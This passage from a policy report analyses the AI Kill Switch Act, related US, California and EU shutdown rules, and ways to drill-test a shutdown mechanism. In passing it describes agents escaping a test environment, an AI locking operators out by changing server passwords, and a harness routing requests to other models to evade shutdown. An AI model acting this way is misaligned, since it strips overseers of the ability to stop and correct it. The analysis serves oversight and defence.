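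Both thresholds could produce odd results. If cloud prices fell by 40 per cent, the cost of a model's computing would drop from $150 million to $90 million, and the model might no longer count even though it hadn't changed. The revenue test uses the previous year's revenue, and Fable 5 earned nothing in 2025 because Anthropic hadn't released it. If each model has to earn the $500 million alone, the bill would have exempted Fable 5 on the day the government suspended it. A court might instead add up the revenue from all of a company's covered models. The Secretary would have to update both definitions within 90 days and then every year, so the rules could settle these questions.

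Even if Fable 5 had met both thresholds, the Secretary would have needed a covered incident to issue an emergency order. Amazon's researchers found the jailbreak by testing the model, and the bill excludes anything that happens in red-teaming (attacking a system on purpose to find its flaws) or other structured testing. An order would have been hard to justify on the published facts. The government could still have used export controls, which the bill does not change, so Rozenshtein's complaint about the lack of a standard would apply to that route even under the bill.

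The testing exclusion also makes it doubtful that the bill would have covered the Hugging Face incident. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) notes that the breach began during a test with a model that OpenAI hadn't released. The bill defines red-teaming as taking place in a controlled environment, so the Secretary could argue that the exclusion stopped applying when the agents left that environment. OpenAI could reply that the whole exercise was "other structured testing", which the bill doesn't define.

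The bill is also unclear about agents that a company uses only for its own work. Broadband Breakfast reads it as covering only systems offered to third parties, but the text also permits a wider reading. A company that qualifies through one model has to be able to stop "a covered technology of such covered entity", and an unreleased model can pass the $100 million test. If the narrower reading is right, a developer could run thousands of agents on its best model for months with no legal duty to be able to stop them. This would be a serious gap because those agents work closest to the developer's own controls.

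Publishers of open weights are mostly outside the bill. Lieu confirmed this in August and explained that a company can't fix a model once people have downloaded and changed it (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year*, 2026). A cloud company that hosts someone else's open model could be covered if it earned enough. But if seven hosts each earned $100 million from the same model, none would reach the threshold, even though they earned $700 million together. When updating the definitions, the Secretary has to consider how developers make weights available, so later rules might include open-weight models. Those rules could at least require publishers to report incidents.

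The bill also has no exception for deployments that a provider can't reach, such as Claude Gov. Read strictly, it would require Anthropic to build the kill switch that the defence department feared.

### California's vetoed bill and the EU's powers

California's legislature passed a similar requirement in 2024, in SB 1047. Before it began training a covered model, a developer would have had to be able to carry out a "full shutdown". Covered models were generally those trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and $100 million of computing. A full shutdown meant stopping the model's training, and stopping the model and all its derivatives from running wherever the developer controlled them. Derivatives included unmodified copies, but the developer would have had no duty to stop copies on other people's computers. Without this limit, nobody could have lawfully published the weights of a covered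 model.

SB 1047 went further than the AI Kill Switch Act on internal use because its shutdown requirement applied during training, before the developer had any customers. It also required operators of large computing clusters to be able to shut down the resources of any customer using enough computing power to train a covered model. This could have stopped copied weights from running on a very large rented cluster, but not one copy of Kimi K3 running on 32 processors. The bill gave no official an emergency power like the Secretary's, and the state's attorney general would have had to go to court.

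Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024. He argued that a law based on the size and cost of models could give the public a false sense of security, since smaller specialised models might be just as dangerous. The criticism also applies to the federal bill's $100 million threshold. On September 18, 2026, however, Newsom ordered an expert panel to draft an AI safety guide and to consider a kill switch for advanced systems as one option.

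Article 93 of the European Union's AI Act already lets the European Commission request that a provider of a general-purpose model restrict the model's availability, withdraw it or recall it. The Act's original timetable allowed the Commission to enforce these rules from August 2, 2026. A provider that ignores such a request risks a fine of up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For the company with revenue of $36.5 billion, 3 per cent is about $1.1 billion, equal to 55 days of the American bill's maximum fine.

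Under the EU AI Act, a withdrawal prevents an AI system in the supply chain from reaching the market, while a recall aims to get it returned, taken out of service or disabled. Both are easy to apply to a hosted model, because the provider can refuse requests from Europe. With open weights, a withdrawal can remove the official download, but a recall depends on every user agreeing to delete their copy. Article 93 lets the Commission demand either measure but doesn't require providers to build a shutdown mechanism in advance, so the provider has to work out how to comply.

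### Other American bills and where they stand

Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, proposed a simpler mandate in the AI Emergency Button Act. Any company selling an advanced model in the United States would need a kill switch, and the company would decide when to use it. Anews' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026) reports that Kennedy asked the Senate on September 16 to speed the bill through by unanimous consent, which a single senator can block. Rand Paul, a Kentucky Republican, blocked it. He asked whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into software that analyses prescriptions, and proposed a committee to study the risks of superintelligent AI first. Kennedy refused. He conceded that his bill was imperfect but called it necessary, according to The New York Sun's *Rand Paul Spikes Kennedy’s Bill To Mandate AI ‘Kill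 Switches’*.

Paul's example is a weaker argument against the AI Kill Switch Act. A clinic that uses a large model to check prescriptions wouldn't earn $500 million by offering the model to others, so the Act would place no duty on it. The clinic would still lose the software if the company behind the model had to shut the model down.

On September 9, Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, announced the Stop Rogue AI Act, which concerns the organisations where AI agents run. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) describes guidelines from NIST on how to track agents, verify who built them and monitor their actions. IANS's *US lawmakers seek controls on rogue AI* (2026) reports that the two had introduced the bill by September 21 and that the standards would also cover shutting agents down in government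 and corporate networks. This would complement a switch at the developer, because an organisation that keeps a list of its agents can stop one without cutting off everyone else's access to the model.

Under the bipartisan FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July, the Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict a company's AI development if its actions presented an "imminent catastrophic risk". This power could apply before an incident and to unreleased models, two situations that the AI Kill Switch Act handles poorly. Moran has also introduced an AI Incident Reporting Act. *AI models are escaping their cages. It’s time for a kill switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026) says that the reporting bill would give developers seven days to report dangerous capabilities, security breaches and safety incidents, while the AI Kill Switch Act would give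 them 15 days to report a covered incident.

| Measure | Who can decide on a shutdown | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act | The company, or the Secretary of Homeland Security after an incident | In the House Homeland Security Committee |
| AI Emergency Button Act | The company | Not passed; Paul blocked the fast route in September |
| Stop Rogue AI Act | The organisation running the agent, with NIST's standards as a guide | Introduced in September; not passed |
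| FRONTIER Act | The Secretary of Commerce, for a company's development work | Introduced in July; not passed |
| California's SB 1047 | The developer | Vetoed in 2024 |
| EU AI Act | The European Commission, by a request backed with fines | In force |

The American bills expire if Congress doesn't pass them before its term ends in early January 2027, though members can reintroduce them. Lieu wants Congress to pass his bill before then. House Democrats elected him chair of their caucus in November, which will give him more influence over the agenda in the next Congress.

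Democrats will control both chambers of Congress from January, by at least 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). But President Trump threatened before the election to become "Mr. Veto" if Republicans lost (Giella, 2026, *What Trump has said about AI kill switch as Democrats take Congress*). Overriding a veto takes two thirds of each chamber. If everyone voted and all Democrats were in favour, supporters would need about 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate.

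Support crosses party lines, but Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) describes the scope and timing of any law as uncertain under divided government. Trump has so far preferred what he calls self-policing. The voluntary accord he signed with the heads of leading AI companies in September largely concerns internal and external audits, according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026).

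### Whether a switch would come in time

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, says in Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* that it is "very unlikely" the government could immediately use a law like the AI Kill Switch Act to solve a cyber intrusion. The bill's timetable supports his view. A company has 15 days to report an incident, enough time for an agent acting once a second to take about 1.3 million actions. The Secretary then has to consult two other officials.

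But the company can use its switch without waiting for an order. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, which supports the bill, points out that no law guarantees that the biggest developers can shut their systems down. Thierer's objection is therefore much stronger against the emergency power than against the duty to maintain the four abilities.

The emergency power could still help when an outsider sees the problem first. ControlAI, a group that campaigns for limits on advanced AI, argues in *An AI 'Kill Switch'* that an employee of one company who notices a fault in another's system might need hours or days to reach the right people. The group also wants governments to be able to stop several companies at once, but an order under the bill applies only to the company involved in the incident.

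That limit matters if an agent can change models. Thinh Nguyen, a law professor quoted in USA Today's *AI ‘kill switch’ could shut internet*, distinguishes the model from the harness, the program around it that stores the agent's memory and passes on its requests. If OpenAI refuses a request, the harness can send it to Anthropic, then to a model in another country. Nguyen says a harness can be as short as 20 or 30 lines of code, and concludes that only shutting down the whole internet would be certain to stop the agent.

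This is true if a guarantee is required, but that standard is too high. An agent's harness can't choose an action without a model, and it needs a working credential for each hosted model. If providers share what they know about the agent, each can refuse it access, and the agent then has to find model weights it can run elsewhere. A shared alert would therefore stop many agents that a single company's switch would miss.

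### Abuse and unclear triggers

Thierer also calls a mandated switch over an information system "an extraordinarily dangerous capability if it's abused". Congress considered an emergency switch for the internet in 2010, but supporters dropped the idea, partly because of fears that it would threaten free speech and create a single point of failure. The dispute between Anthropic and the defence department illustrates the concern about abuse. TechRound's *Should Governments Have The Power To Switch Off The World’s Most Powerful* cites a federal judge's finding that the attempt to blacklist the company was probably unlawful retaliation for its speech, though an appeals court later upheld a ban under another statute. A government willing to punish an AI company through its purchasing rules might also be tempted to do so with a shutdown order.

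Supporters can reply that the government shut down two models in June without a defined incident, a proportionate response, a report to Congress or a route to court, all of which the bill would require. But these safeguards are weaker than they look. The official who issues an order would also decide the first appeal, and the definition of lost control is loose enough to cover many ordinary malfunctions. The company must also be able to suspend an individual account that the Secretary identifies as a risk, even if the risk is only a violation of the company's terms of service, and an emergency order could include that suspension.

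A time limit on shutdown orders would reduce the danger with little downside. Federal judges can normally restrain someone for only 14 days without hearing their side. If shutdown orders also lapsed after 14 days unless a court extended them, the government could still act within hours, but it couldn't keep a disfavoured company closed by doing nothing.

Klaassen and Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, argue that it remains "dangerously unclear" who would operate a kill switch, what it would shut off and when its use would be justified. The AI Kill Switch Act is fairly clear about who would operate it, but much vaguer about what a shutdown includes and when an unintended goal becomes serious enough to justify one. If Congress also passed the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary of Commerce would have a separate power with a different trigger, in addition to export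 controls. Two departments could then give a company conflicting instructions, such as one to suspend a model entirely and another to keep it running for hospitals.

### A false floor and a new target

A required switch could also make companies less careful. Thierer warns of "a sort of false baseline of safety", in which companies meet the government's standard and stop competing to exceed it. He compares AI with commercial drones, which he says the United States held back with years of approvals while China took the lead. The comparison isn't very close, because the AI Kill Switch Act doesn't make companies wait for approval before releasing a model. Lieu likewise tells critics that the bill doesn't slow companies down as they build models.

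Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network, who also supports the bill, expects it to speed up deployment: "Brakes are the reason cars go fast." Customers may well trust an agent more if they know someone can stop it. But Beall's argument and Thierer's both depend on whether the switch works. If a company can satisfy the rule with an untested written procedure, customers will trust its agent more than they should, and Thierer will have been right about the false baseline.

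The Washington Examiner opinion piece *An ‘AI kill switch’ won’t stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026) presents the switch as the danger. A control that can stop a model used by banks and hospitals would certainly attract attackers, but the bill doesn't create a central control for them to seize. Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* explains that Homeland Security would have no shutdown button and no direct access to developers' servers. The companies would carry out the orders, and their administrators can already stop their own services.

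The bill also creates a risk of forged orders. A company that faces a fine of $20 million a day has a strong reason to obey at once, and the bill doesn't specify how the company should check that an order is genuine. The department could sign its orders cryptographically, and the company could confirm them by calling a number it already has. A full shutdown could also require approval from two employees, so that one stolen login isn't enough. Each check adds a few minutes, but that delay is reasonable because without checks a stranger could shut down the service with an e-mail.

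### How to test a switch

The bill requires an audit after an emergency order but doesn't explicitly require a drill beforehand. Without a drill, a company may first discover that its switch doesn't work during an emergency. *AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, 2026) lists what officials would have to establish in an incident: where it originates, which measure would stop it with the least disruption, who controls that measure and how to reach them, and how to verify the result. A drill can test all of this by giving participants an invented incident and having them find the answers themselves.

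The timing should start when the order arrives. Suppose a provider receives a test order at three o'clock on a Sunday morning. The employee on call answers after 12 minutes and spends 8 minutes confirming that the order is genuine. The gateway starts refusing requests a minute later. The last server receives the change after another 15 minutes, and the longest-running job takes 10 more to finish, for a total of 46 minutes. An engineer who tested only the gateway would report one minute and miss the 20 minutes spent reaching the employee and confirming the order.

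To find when that period ends, auditors need to send requests continuously from several regions, as Leon did with deleted Google keys. They should use every kind of credential the provider accepts, test access through the cloud platforms that sell the same model, and leave some batches and long agent sessions running. An error at the gateway doesn't prove that the model has stopped. If 10,000 servers hold the model and the command reaches 99.9 per cent of them, ten can still run it. Auditors should therefore compare the provider's list of servers with evidence from another source, such as power use or network traffic.

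For narrower measures, auditors also have to count the harmless requests that the switch blocks. Suppose a provider tries to suspend a harmful pattern of use that appears in 100 of about a million requests. A classifier that catches 99 per cent of these and wrongly blocks 1 per cent of the others would stop 99 harmful requests and about 10,000 harmless ones. That may be acceptable for an hour in an emergency but not for a month. The auditors could then recommend narrowing the rule or suspending the accounts responsible.

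The drill should also assume that something has gone wrong with the provider's own controls. In the Washington Examiner's opening scenario, an AI system has changed the passwords on its servers and locked out the people trying to stop it. Auditors can reproduce this safely by disabling the usual administrator accounts and asking staff to stop a test copy of the model without those accounts. If staff can't stop it, the switch depends on credentials that a rogue agent might steal or change. A separate shutdown method, such as cutting power at the data centre, needs its own test.

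A single success proves little about reliability. If a switch fails with probability p each time, and the trials are independent, then:

chance of n successes in a row = (1 − p)ⁿ

A shutdown mechanism that fails 26 per cent of the time would still have a 5 per cent chance of passing ten drills in a row. Showing that the failure rate is below 5 per cent, by the same standard, takes 59 successes in a row. With one drill a year, that would take until the 2080s, whereas weekly tests on small groups of servers would take little more than a year. Small tests can't reveal every problem that appears when everything stops at once, so the provider would still need an occasional full-scale exercise.

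After the model stops, auditors should check that the preserved weights match the originals and that the logs cover the final minutes. Cutting the power immediately may lose data the servers haven't yet written to disk, so the provider may have to choose between stopping a few seconds sooner and keeping a better record. Auditors should also watch the restart, because a provider that restores every session automatically may restart the faulty agent with the same instructions and credentials.
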